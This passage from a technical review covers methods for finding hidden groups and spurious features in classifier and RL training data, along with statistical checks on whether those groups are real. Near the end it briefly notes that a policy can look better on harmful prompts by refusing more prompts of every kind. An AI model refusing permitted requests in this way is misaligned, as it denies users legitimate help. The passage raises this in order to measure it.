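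The choice of $Z$ strongly affects accuracy. On a version of CelebA in which smiling correlated with gender, ordinary training had a worst-case test accuracy of 47.6%. *ZIN* also scored 47.6% with one other annotated attribute as $Z$, but 67.3% with seven. Invariant learning with the gender labels scored 75.0%. In a task of recognising land cover from satellite data, using location as $Z$ gave 66.1% on a new continent, against 62.5% for climate. The team attributes this to climate helping to predict land cover directly, which violates the first condition. EIIL scored 64.8% with no auxiliary variable, so a badly chosen $Z$ can give worse results than a method that relies instead on an assumption that happens to hold.

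Someone therefore has to know roughly how $Z$ relates to the label, and statistics can't supply all of that knowledge. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a procedure for finding spurious features in preference data. After two other tests, the procedure prompts a language model to make a judgement about the task, namely whether the feature measures the quality of the work or only the circumstances of its selection.

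Even correct environment labels don't help if the environments are too alike. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) use a number $\gamma$ to measure how much the spurious features shift between environments. In one linear model with Gaussian noise, if the relationship between the spurious features and the label is the same in every environment, no amount of data identifies the invariant features. Otherwise, the number of examples needed grows as $1/\gamma^2$, provided the environments vary in enough directions. A few very different sources can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

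Zhou and colleagues' experiments on real images provide weaker support. On Waterbirds, invariant learning's worst-group accuracy was 74% in the less diverse setting and 86% in the one they call more diverse, but birds and backgrounds were also less correlated in the second setting. Accuracy with ordinary training, which ignores environments, rose from 68% to 84%, so most of the gain probably came from easier data.

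### Anonymous preferences

Preference data have a similar problem. Suppose people choose answer A over answer B in 56% of comparisons. Perhaps every user chooses A 56% of the time. Or perhaps 80% of users choose it 70% of the time and the other 20% choose it only 1% of the time, which also comes to about 56%. Under the usual reward model, where the probability of choosing A is $\sigma(r_A-r_B)$, the average reward difference is $\ln(0.56/0.44)=0.24$ in the first population. In the second it is

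$$0.8\ln\frac{0.70}{0.30}+0.2\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99}\approx-0.24$$

So A is better on average for the first population and B for the second, but the pooled comparisons look the same for both. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method can learn in general which is better on average without information about the annotators. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that training on anonymous comparisons can reach at most one set of preference parameters, no matter which questions developers choose, but that weighting individuals' labels removes this restriction.

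MaxMin-RLHF avoids the impossibility result because its data record which comparisons came from the same person. Several comparisons from each user would soon reveal the 20% who almost always reject A. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) notes that some disagreement may not reflect lasting differences between people, because a forced choice hides when someone had no clear preference.

### Two criteria for inferred groups

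Chen and colleagues take a classifier with inferred groups and work out what those groups must be like for invariant learning to remove a shortcut. Their falsity exposure criterion concerns any feature $h$ computed from the spurious features $X_{sp}$. If $h$ has the same relationship with the label in every group, it must have no relationship with the label at all:

$$P(Y\mid h,g)=P(Y\mid h,g')\ \text{for all }g,g'\quad\Rightarrow\quad P(Y\mid h)=P(Y)$$

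Otherwise invariant learning keeps $h$, because nothing in the groups shows that it is unreliable.

EIIL can violate this criterion when there are two shortcuts. For example, suppose the background in a set of bird pictures matches the bird 90% of the time and a coloured frame matches it 80% of the time, with the two matches independent within each kind of bird. A reference model that uses both shortcuts follows the background when they disagree. EIIL then puts the pictures with matching backgrounds in one group and the rest in the other. This split exposes the background as a shortcut, but the frame still matches the bird in 80% of each group, so the final classifier can keep using the frame.

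The label balance criterion requires every group to contain the labels in the same proportions. To see why, suppose the bird's shape suggests the right type 80% of the time, for waterbirds and landbirds alike. In a group with equal numbers of each, a bird that looks like a waterbird is one with probability 0.8. In a group with three waterbirds to every landbird, the probability is

$$\frac{0.8\times0.75}{0.8\times0.75+0.2\times0.25}\approx0.92$$

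A classifier that uses only the bird's shape now violates the invariance condition, so training penalises the classifier it should find. This happens in real data such as MultiNLI, where the ratios of one label to another were 2.87 and 0.17 in the two groups that EIIL inferred.

Chen and colleagues' fix, SCILL, groups examples by what the shortcut predicts instead of by whether its prediction was right. It takes a reference model that relies on shortcuts and compares the model's outputs for examples with different labels. If a t-test shows a clear difference, SCILL splits the examples at the median output and repeats the test within each half. It stops splitting when the shortcut does little to predict the label within any group. SCILL then weights each example by $P(y)/P(y\mid g)$, which gives every group the same label proportions as the full data. If a label makes up half the data but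 three quarters of a group, its examples in that group get a weight of 2/3, and examples with the other label get a weight of 2.

The team tested this on digits with two shortcuts, a colour and a patch, and enough wrong labels that a perfect classifier would score only 75%. When the shortcuts changed, ordinary training and EIIL both scored 50.6%, and SCILL scored 62.5%. SCILL's lead over EIIL shrank from 12 points to 4 when the team chose both methods' settings using data like the test data. On HANS, a test set where words shared by two sentences no longer show that one follows from the other, ordinary training scored 64.9%, EIIL 65.4% and SCILL 69.1%.

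Both parts of the repair seem necessary. Without the weights, SCILL fell to 51.0% on the digits and 64.3% on HANS. It also did worse when the data was split too finely, scoring 55.5% on the digits with 15 groups.

The method still needs prior knowledge, because its guarantee requires a reference model that uses only shortcuts. For HANS, this model was trained on hand-made features of sentence structure, which required guessing the shortcut in advance. The theory also assumes that real and spurious features are independent once the label is known. The prompt example violates this assumption if success is the label, because mathematics prompts tend to be long among both successes and failures.

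### Groups that a classifier can separate

A classifier that sees only the length of a prompt can't put all the mathematics in one group. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, build a method around this limit. Given a family $\mathcal F$ of yes-or-no functions, a group $S$ is computationally identifiable if some $f$ in the family satisfies

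$$f(x,y)=1\ \text{ if and only if }\ (x,y)\in S$$

where $x$ is the input and $y$ the label. "Longer than 200 words" identifies the long prompts exactly. No threshold on length identifies the mathematics prompts, though it gets 90% of them right in the example.

Poor separation also hides real gaps. If one discovered group is 55% mathematics and the other 45%, the real gap of 0.4 between subjects shrinks to 0.04 between the groups. *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration* (2026) reports simulations in which sorting uncertain cases into the likelier of two groups recovered less than a tenth of the true difference. So a small gap between discovered groups is poor evidence that the policy does equally well everywhere.

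Adversarially reweighted learning trains an adversary alongside the main classifier. The adversary reads each example's input and label, and outputs a score $f_\phi$ between 0 and 1. The example's weight in training is

$$\lambda_i=1+n\frac{f_\phi(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j f_\phi(x_j,y_j)}$$

so every example keeps a weight of at least 1, and those in regions with many errors get more. A linear adversary worked best on the small datasets in the study. Such a simple model can't single out wrong labels scattered at random, which gives some protection against them. On COMPAS, where the labels are noisy, the method's worst-group AUC was 0.658, compared with 0.572 for a method that trains on high-loss examples wherever they are. But ordinary training scored 0.674.

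On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, worst-group AUC rose from 0.867 to 0.881. Lahoti and colleagues relate the difference between datasets to how well a linear model could predict the hidden groups. The model predicted race with 90% accuracy on Adult and 61% on COMPAS. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak because it covers only three datasets and noisy labels could also explain the COMPAS result. Accuracy is also a crude measure, since always guessing the largest group scores 90% if that group is 90% of the data.

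The same limit applies to variance penalties like the one Zheng and colleagues use. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that a penalty on differences between environments has no effect on the features a model learns unless the inputs predict the environment, and it checks whether they do before training. Such a penalty therefore cannot help a policy serve a group of users whose prompts look like everyone else's, however badly the policy performs for them.

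### A policy that changes its own data

These theorems are all about supervised prediction from fixed distributions, but the impossibility result still applies to any single batch of rollouts. Once the policy has generated its responses, the prompts, responses and rewards form an ordinary dataset. If two explanations predict the same distribution, no algorithm can choose between them from that dataset alone.

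But a developer who trains a policy can also make new data, which the theorem doesn't account for. Shortening the prompts and sampling again creates a second environment. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) likens environments to the control and treatment groups of an experiment. It proves that two auxiliary environments are enough to recover the causal graph if the system has no feedback loops and its mechanisms are invertible.

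Using the training step as an auxiliary variable would generally break the first condition, even though *ZIN* uses time in this way and recording the step requires no extra data collection. The policy's success on mathematics changes as it learns, so the training step helps to predict success even when the subject is known.

If success takes the place of the label in Chen and colleagues' label balance criterion, every group would need the same success rate, so any grouping with a performance gap would violate the criterion. Weights could restore the balance, but they would also remove the gap that the policy is supposed to train on. Nobody has proved that the criterion applies to rewards, but the analogy suggests that the groups best suited to removing a shortcut may differ from those with the widest gap.

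Zhou and colleagues' data requirements assume independent samples from fixed environments, so they don't apply directly to reinforcement learning. Computational identifiability applies more easily, at least when the classifier reads only prompts, because the prompts stay the same as the policy trains.

The theory of performative prediction, which studies models whose predictions change the data they later receive, comes closer to a policy's situation. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), writes $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$, and notes that parameters fitted to the initial data are probably no longer optimal for it. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, prove guarantees for a robust solution when the modeller is wrong about how $\theta$ changes the data. In reinforcement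 learning on a fixed set of prompts, a developer knows part of this relationship exactly, because the policy gives the probability of every response, but doesn't know how future users will change their prompts. Xue and Sun's guarantees are about performance and don't show that an inferred group matches a domain.

### Useful groups that match no domain

A grouping can improve training without corresponding to anything real, so whether it does matters less to someone who only wants a better policy. Lahoti and colleagues compared their method, which doesn't use demographic labels, with weighting the true demographic groups in inverse proportion to their size. Their method had a higher worst-group AUC on Adult (0.881 against 0.877 for the better of two versions of the weighting) and on a law-school dataset (0.798 against 0.784), but a lower one on COMPAS. It probably did better on the first two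 because it adds weight only where the classifier makes mistakes, and membership of a small group doesn't make an example hard.

The prompt example shows how a mismatched grouping can still work. Suppose subject causes the gap, but a developer thinks length does and gives long prompts three times the weight of short ones. Mathematics then makes up 70% of the weight instead of 50%, which is roughly what the policy needs. The 50 short mathematics prompts don't get the extra weight and the 50 long chat prompts get it unnecessarily, but the error is tolerable.

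Giving long prompts more weight stops being tolerable when the developer reuses the rule on another dataset. If 10% of the mathematics and 90% of the chat in that dataset is long, tripling the weight of long prompts would cut the share of mathematics from 50% to 30%. The policy would train least on its weakest subject, and the developer would need results broken down by subject to notice.

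## Testing whether discovered groups are real

A developer who wants to reuse a grouping on new data, or to report that a policy is weak at a particular kind of task, needs evidence that the groups reflect more than the sample they came from. Six checks can provide this evidence. Those that take the least effort come first, so that people don't spend time naming a group whose low rewards were due to chance.

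### Fresh responses to the same prompts

Suppose every prompt has a success rate of 50%. The policy writes eight responses to each, and an algorithm puts the half of the prompts with the fewest correct responses in a "hard" group, breaking ties at random. If $X$ is the number of correct responses to a prompt, its average distance from 4 is

$$\mathbb E|X-4|=\frac{4\binom{8}{4}}{2^8}\approx1.09$$

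The hard group therefore averages 2.91 correct responses out of eight and the other group 5.09, an apparent gap of 0.27 in accuracy between prompts of identical difficulty.

To check for this, the developer keeps the groups fixed, samples new responses, and computes the gap from only the new responses. Both groups now average about 50%. With 500 prompts in each group and eight new responses per prompt, the standard error of the gap is 0.011, so chance will rarely produce a gap above 0.03.

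The original gap is unreliable even when prompts do differ. If half the prompts have a success rate of 40% and the other half 60%, the same procedure gives an apparent gap of 0.32, only slightly more than noise alone produced. On new responses the gap is 0.08, which is less than the true difference of 0.2 because the procedure put 29% of the prompts in the wrong half.

The procedure needs a small change for Zheng and colleagues' classifier, which assigns responses rather than prompts to groups. If it is applied to the new responses, it can sort them by return again and recreate the gap. One fix is to average its probabilities over the first eight responses to a prompt, use that average to assign the prompt to a group, and compute the gap from the next eight responses.

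If the gap between groups remains when the prompts are retested, it shows that some prompts are harder than others for this policy under this reward, but not what the harder prompts have in common. If the gap disappears, the algorithm mostly grouped prompts by chance differences in their rewards.

An algorithm that can assign new prompts to groups should also be tested on prompts it has never seen. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) held out half of their questions for this kind of test. They had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 look up codes in documents full of tables. On the 80 questions they used to select patterns, the error rate was 67 percentage points higher when getting from a project to its code took three lookups instead of one. On the other 80 questions, the difference was 48 points. They had built this difficulty into the task, so the pattern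 was real, but the first estimate was still too high.

### Other seeds, checkpoints and reward models

The next check is to rerun the discovery under different conditions and measure how well the groupings agree. The adjusted Rand index suits this because it corrects for chance agreement.

If agreement is low when only the random seed changes, many groupings fit the data about equally well and the algorithm picks one arbitrarily. Low agreement between checkpoints is less worrying for groups based on success rate, because success rates should change as the policy learns.

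Changing the reward model tests for errors in the reward. If one reward model gives a group low scores and another scores it normally, at least one is wrong about those responses, and people should judge a sample of them. The second reward model should be trained on different comparisons, because two models trained on the same data may share a bias toward long answers.

Dai and colleagues used the Jaccard index to measure how stable EQPO's clusters were between consecutive training steps. The index is the number of pairs of prompts that share a cluster at both steps, divided by the number that share one in at least one of the steps. It stayed above 0.96 from about a third of the way through training, and by the end it was 1.000 in six of the seven datasets.

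This is a much easier test than a new seed, because the policy hardly changes from one step to the next. The Jaccard index is also not corrected for chance, so two random groupings that each put 95% of the prompts in one cluster have an index of about 0.83.

Even high agreement between independent runs leaves the cause open. If long prompts get low rewards, every seed may find the long prompts.

### Random groups of the same sizes

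A search for a performance gap will usually find one, so the developer needs to know how wide a gap the search produces when performance is unrelated to the content of prompts. Shuffling the rewards among the prompts breaks any such link. The developer repeats the shuffle and the entire search perhaps 1,000 times, then checks whether the original gap is wider than 95% of the gaps from shuffled data. This test works only for algorithms that use the content of prompts, because an algorithm that sorts prompts by reward alone finds exactly the same gap after shuffling.

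Repantis and colleagues' procedure, JANUS, applies a similar idea to a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. It shuffles the labels of these properties among the examples to make "decoys", which divide the data into groups of the same sizes as the real properties do. For a given threshold on the size of the gap, it estimates the share of false findings as

$$\frac{(L/K)\,D}{\max(1,R)}$$

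where $L$ is the number of real properties, $K$ the number of decoys, and $R$ and $D$ the numbers of each that pass. Suppose there are 41 properties and 100 decoys, and four properties and five decoys pass. Chance would account for about $0.41\times5=2.05$ of the four, so the estimate is 51%. JANUS requires an estimate of at most 10%, and then a gap of at least 10 points in the same direction on held-out examples.

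The weakness of this rule is that its estimate is zero whenever no decoy passes. Even if none of the 41 properties matters, there is a roughly $41/141=29\%$ chance that one of them, rather than a decoy, has the widest of the 141 gaps. When Repantis and colleagues removed every real pattern from data with these numbers of properties and decoys, JANUS selected at least one property in 23.0% of trials and confirmed one on held-out examples in 8.5%. The corresponding rates for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses, were 4.6% and 1.4%. Using 1,000 decoys reduced JANUS's false confirmations to 3.7%.

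With the same 10% limit, both methods confirmed the same six patterns on the table task and none on two public question-answering benchmarks. A conventional permutation test with a correction for multiple testing therefore looks like the better choice.

Results on the two benchmarks also differed with and without such a check. SliceLine, a tool that searches for groups with high error rates, found some on both. But the samples had only 150 and 115 questions, so JANUS could easily have missed moderate weaknesses. In simulations of the same size, it confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be at least 36 points for JANUS to confirm it in about 80% of trials.

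*ProbeLLM* (2026) groups language models' failures automatically. It reports a correlation of 0.864 between a model's average error rate and its number of failure clusters, and interprets the number of clusters as a measure of how diverse the failures are. But a model that makes more errors also supplies more points to cluster, so the number of clusters could rise even if the failures were all alike. A similar control, clustering the same number of failures from each model, would help separate these explanations.

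Random groups can also serve as a control for training, as in EQPO's experiment. But their mean rewards are nearly equal, so a rule that favours weak groups will give the random groups nearly equal weights. To test whether membership matters, the developer can record the weights from the original run and apply them to random groups of the same sizes. If the policy improves just as much, the discovered membership wasn't responsible for the improvement.

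### Known labels, corrected for chance

Most datasets have some labels, even if only the source of each prompt. Suppose 700 of 1,000 prompts test helpfulness and 300 test harmlessness, and the algorithm's hard group contains 350 helpfulness prompts and 150 harmlessness prompts. Helpfulness prompts make up 70% of the hard group, but they also make up 70% of the other group and of the whole dataset, so the grouping gives no information about the type of prompt.

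The adjusted Rand index makes this correction. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of prompts in discovered group $i$ with label $j$, let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the totals for each group and label, and let $n$ be the number of prompts. The index counts pairs of prompts:

$$S=\sum_{i,j}\binom{n_{ij}}2,\qquad A=\sum_i\binom{a_i}2,\qquad B=\sum_j\binom{b_j}2$$

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{S-AB/\binom n2}{\frac12(A+B)-AB/\binom n2}$$

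$S$ is the number of pairs that share both a group and a label, and $AB/\binom n2$ is the number to expect by chance. In the example, $S$ is 144,500 and the expected number is about 144,605, so the index is −0.001. Other hard groups of 500 prompts would give these results:

| Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts | Share helpfulness | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 150 | 70% | 0.00 |
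| 450 | 50 | 90% | 0.16 |
| 200 | 300 | 40% | 0.36 |

The last group contains every harmlessness prompt, yet the index is only 0.36, the highest value possible when two groups of 500 are compared with labels that cover 700 and 300 prompts. The index of 0.109 that Dai and colleagues report for EQPO is therefore hard to judge without knowing their cluster sizes. Publishing the counts along with the index avoids this problem.

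A test can also favor groups that are homogeneous or groups that are complete. Ten small clusters containing only harmlessness prompts would be perfectly homogeneous, but no single cluster would contain all the harmlessness prompts. *CB-SLICE* (2026) argues for homogeneity because small, homogeneous groups can isolate particular kinds of failure within a broad one. That is reasonable for diagnosis but riskier for training, since homogeneity tends to rise as groups get smaller and is perfect when each example is its own group.

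If a discovered group closely matches a known label, the developer can usually use the label instead. A group that matches no known label might still be a real domain that nobody has labelled.

Researchers can also reverse this check and test how often an algorithm finds a weakness they know is there. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) built 1,235 such tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each test had a model and a known group on which the model did badly. The group was a rare subclass, a set of examples connected with a misleading correlation, or a part of the data with many wrong labels. The paper's algorithm, also called Domino, identified 36% of the groups, and no earlier method identified more than 23%.

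Some of the tests used simulated predictions instead of a trained model. A trained model might have a second weakness that the team didn't know about, and an algorithm that found that weakness would be marked as failing. In the simulations, the team placed any errors outside the known group at random.

In tests on photographs with trained classifiers, embeddings from general pretrained networks scored nearly 15 percentage points higher than the classifier's own activations, which GEORGE uses. The score was the share of the ten examples most strongly assigned to a discovered group that belonged to the known group. The difference was much smaller for groups caused by a misleading correlation, probably because a classifier that relies on a feature also represents it in its activations. For those groups, sorting examples by their true and predicted labels worked better than Domino's clustering.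 The best method therefore depends on the cause of the weakness, which a developer usually doesn't know in advance.

These scores are also more favourable than a developer should expect in training. Ten correct examples are enough to help someone recognise a group, but a training method reweights all of its members. Finding a group of mislabelled examples also counts as a success here, but training harder on that group would teach the model the errors.

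### Names that predict new examples

Domino also chooses a phrase to describe each group. In tests on photographs, it ranked the correct name or a synonym first among thousands of candidates 35% to 41% of the time, depending on the type of group. People can also name the groups, but a name that fits the examples may still not describe the model's behavior correctly.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer-science students. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 photographs and, for each set, described a kind of photograph on which they thought an object-detection model did badly. The sets came from Domino, from a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the model's errors. The team then gathered photographs that matched each description, whether or not the model had failed on them. A description counted as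 correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on photographs of the same object in general.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Photographs out of 20 that fit the description |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

The percentages cover the 136 of 180 descriptions for which the team found at least 15 matching photographs. Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. PlaneSpot's groups looked just as coherent as Domino's, but they led to far fewer correct descriptions.

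Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick out the model's errors within a kind of photograph. For example, a group of twenty snowy scenes that the model got wrong can make it seem bad at snowy scenes, even if it gets most others right.

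People also disagreed about what the sets showed. Three students described each set, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the two algorithms' sets. For 30% of the sets, all three descriptions were different. One set that all three students agreed on showed broccoli on pizza.

The students could see which photographs the model had got wrong, and the annotators of AGRO's groups saw the model's predictions. A stricter test for prompts would hide the responses and rewards. One set of readers would see 20 prompts from the group and 20 from outside it, and describe how they differ. Other readers would use the description to sort 100 new prompts, half of them from the group. Guessing would get 50% right on average, with a standard error of 5 points, so a score of 70% would be clear evidence that the description helps readers tell the group's prompts from others.

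The developer should then measure the policy on new prompts that fit the description, chosen without regard to reward. Both results matter because readers might correctly identify a group as "prompts containing a table" even though the policy does well on most prompts with tables.

Labelling the members of a candidate group also takes work. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes having an algorithm choose which examples a person should confirm or reject, and tests the approach on toxicity classification.

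If nobody can describe the group, it may combine several small weaknesses or depend on something people don't notice. It could still help training, but a developer couldn't tell users which prompts to avoid.

### Changing the suspected feature

A good description can predict low rewards without identifying their cause, as with the long prompts that were mostly mathematics. The most direct test is to change only the described feature.

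Suppose the policy succeeds on 44% of a weak group and 76% of the other prompts, and the developer suspects that a confusing table layout is the cause. The developer takes 100 prompts from the weak group, reformats the tables, and samples eight responses to each version. If success rises to 60%, the layout accounts for about half of the gap. If it rises only to 45%, the layout probably explains little of the gap. Randomness in the responses adds a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points to the difference, though the effect may also vary from prompt to prompt.

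Two more edits make the result more convincing. Adding the confusing layout to prompts from the stronger group should lower their success rate. Rewriting prompts about as heavily while keeping the layout should make little difference, which checks whether editing helped simply by making the prompts clearer.

If the rewards come from a learned model, the developer should also edit responses. If padding a short, correct answer with empty sentences raises its score, the reward model is at least partly causing the low rewards. Human judges can confirm that the padding didn't make the answer better.

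The table task of Repantis and colleagues shows why statistical confirmation can't replace this step. Five of the six patterns that JANUS confirmed involved long chains of lookups, so they probably had a single cause. In several errors, the model returned a code from the middle of the chain, which fits that explanation. In the sixth pattern, the error rate was 28 points lower when the necessary rows came late in the tables. Repantis and colleagues treat this as an association specific to their experiment. Moving the rows within the same documents would show whether their position affects the error rate.

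### Judging the trained policy

To show that training on a discovered group improved the policy, the developer needs test data from real domains that weren't used to find the groups, with results for each domain as well as the average. Evidence that the group is real doesn't show that the policy improved.

Paranjape and colleagues ran this kind of test on text classifiers. They trained the classifiers on MultiNLI or a set of film reviews, then tested them on other datasets for the same task. The table gives the average change in accuracy compared with ordinary training, in percentage points, calculated from their results for each dataset.

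| Method | Seven other sets of sentence pairs | Six other sets of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | −3.9 | −0.4 |
| EIIL | −1.4 | −22.7 |
| AGRO | +1.2 | +0.6 |

Two of the three discovery methods made the classifiers worse on new data. AGRO's average gain on sentence pairs was small, and more than half of it came from one dataset, where accuracy rose from 30.2% to 34.9%. The average alone would look like a general improvement.

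A developer who keeps the checkpoint that does best on the discovered groups is relying on those groups being right. On MultiNLI, Paranjape and colleagues first chose GEORGE's classifier by its performance on the worst discovered cluster, and it scored 54.3% on the known difficult group. When they chose by the known group instead, it scored 76.0%. AGRO scored 82.3% either way, so discovered groups can work, but the developer has no way to know beforehand whether they will. In GEORGE's case, a developer could have noticed the problem from average accuracy, which was 58.4% with the first choice and 85.4% with the second.

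Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, studied the choice more systematically. They trained over 10,000 classifiers with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. On six of the datasets, they compared several rules for choosing a checkpoint without group labels. The loss below is the drop in worst-group test accuracy compared with choosing the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy.

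| Rule for choosing | Average loss, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worst class | 1.8 |
| Highest average of the class accuracies | 2.7 |
| Highest worst-class F1 | 5.1 |
| Highest overall AUC | 8.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy requires only the ordinary labels, such as "blond" and "not blond". It probably works because the groups in these datasets are often combinations of a class and another attribute, so the worst group tends to belong to the class on which the model is least accurate. The losses varied a lot between datasets and averaged 5.0 points on CelebA.

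A policy that writes open-ended answers has no classes, so this rule doesn't carry over directly. The nearest equivalent is the reward on the worst existing category, such as a task type or source. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, and it would fail if the weakness were spread across all the categories.

Their comparison also gives reason for caution about discovery methods in general. With no group labels for training or model selection, Just Train Twice averaged 60.1% worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for ordinary training. Sampling the classes equally often gave 64.3%. Existing methods helped with misleading correlations and rare classes, but they helped little when an attribute was uncommon and not at all when it was missing from the training data.

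Later work hasn't settled how to choose without group labels. Pezeshki and colleagues' rule for XRM counts replaced labels, so it relies on class labels and has no obvious counterpart for a policy.

It is reasonable to choose the policy checkpoint with the best result on the worst known validation domain, provided the average stays above a limit set beforehand. Discovered groups can then help decide between otherwise similar checkpoints. The final score should come from separate test prompts, because choosing the checkpoint with the best validation result tends to overstate its performance. For example, if 20 checkpoints are equally good and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.02, the best-looking one will appear about 0.04 better than it is.

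Worst-group accuracy shouldn't be the only measure. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy often had lower worst-case precision, meaning that more of their predictions of some class were wrong. On QoQ-Med3-8B, the version of EQPO without demographic labels similarly narrowed the F1 gap but widened the false-discovery gap. For an assistant, a developer might report unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, because a policy can improve on harmful prompts by refusing more prompts of every kind.

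### Which failures matter

A grouping needs to meet a lower standard to be useful for training than to support a claim about a domain. The table applies only if each check had enough data to detect a difference worth acting on.

| Failure | Use for training? | Claim a real domain? |
|---|---|---|
| The gap disappears on fresh responses | No | No |
| Groups change with the random seed | Yes, if several runs improve results on held-out domains | No |
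| Groups change between checkpoints | Yes, if training keeps updating them | Only if a stable description still fits |
| Low rewards disappear with a better reward model or human judges | No; repair the reward first | No |
| Random groups with the same weights help as much | No; discovery adds nothing | Possibly, but training on it has no special benefit |
| Groups match no known label | Yes | Possibly, if people can name the group and predict its members |
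| People can't describe the groups or predict membership | Yes | No |
| Changing the suspected feature has no effect | Yes | Possibly, but with a different explanation |
| The policy does not improve on held-out domains, or other domains lose more than is acceptable | No | Possibly, but the training method needs to change |
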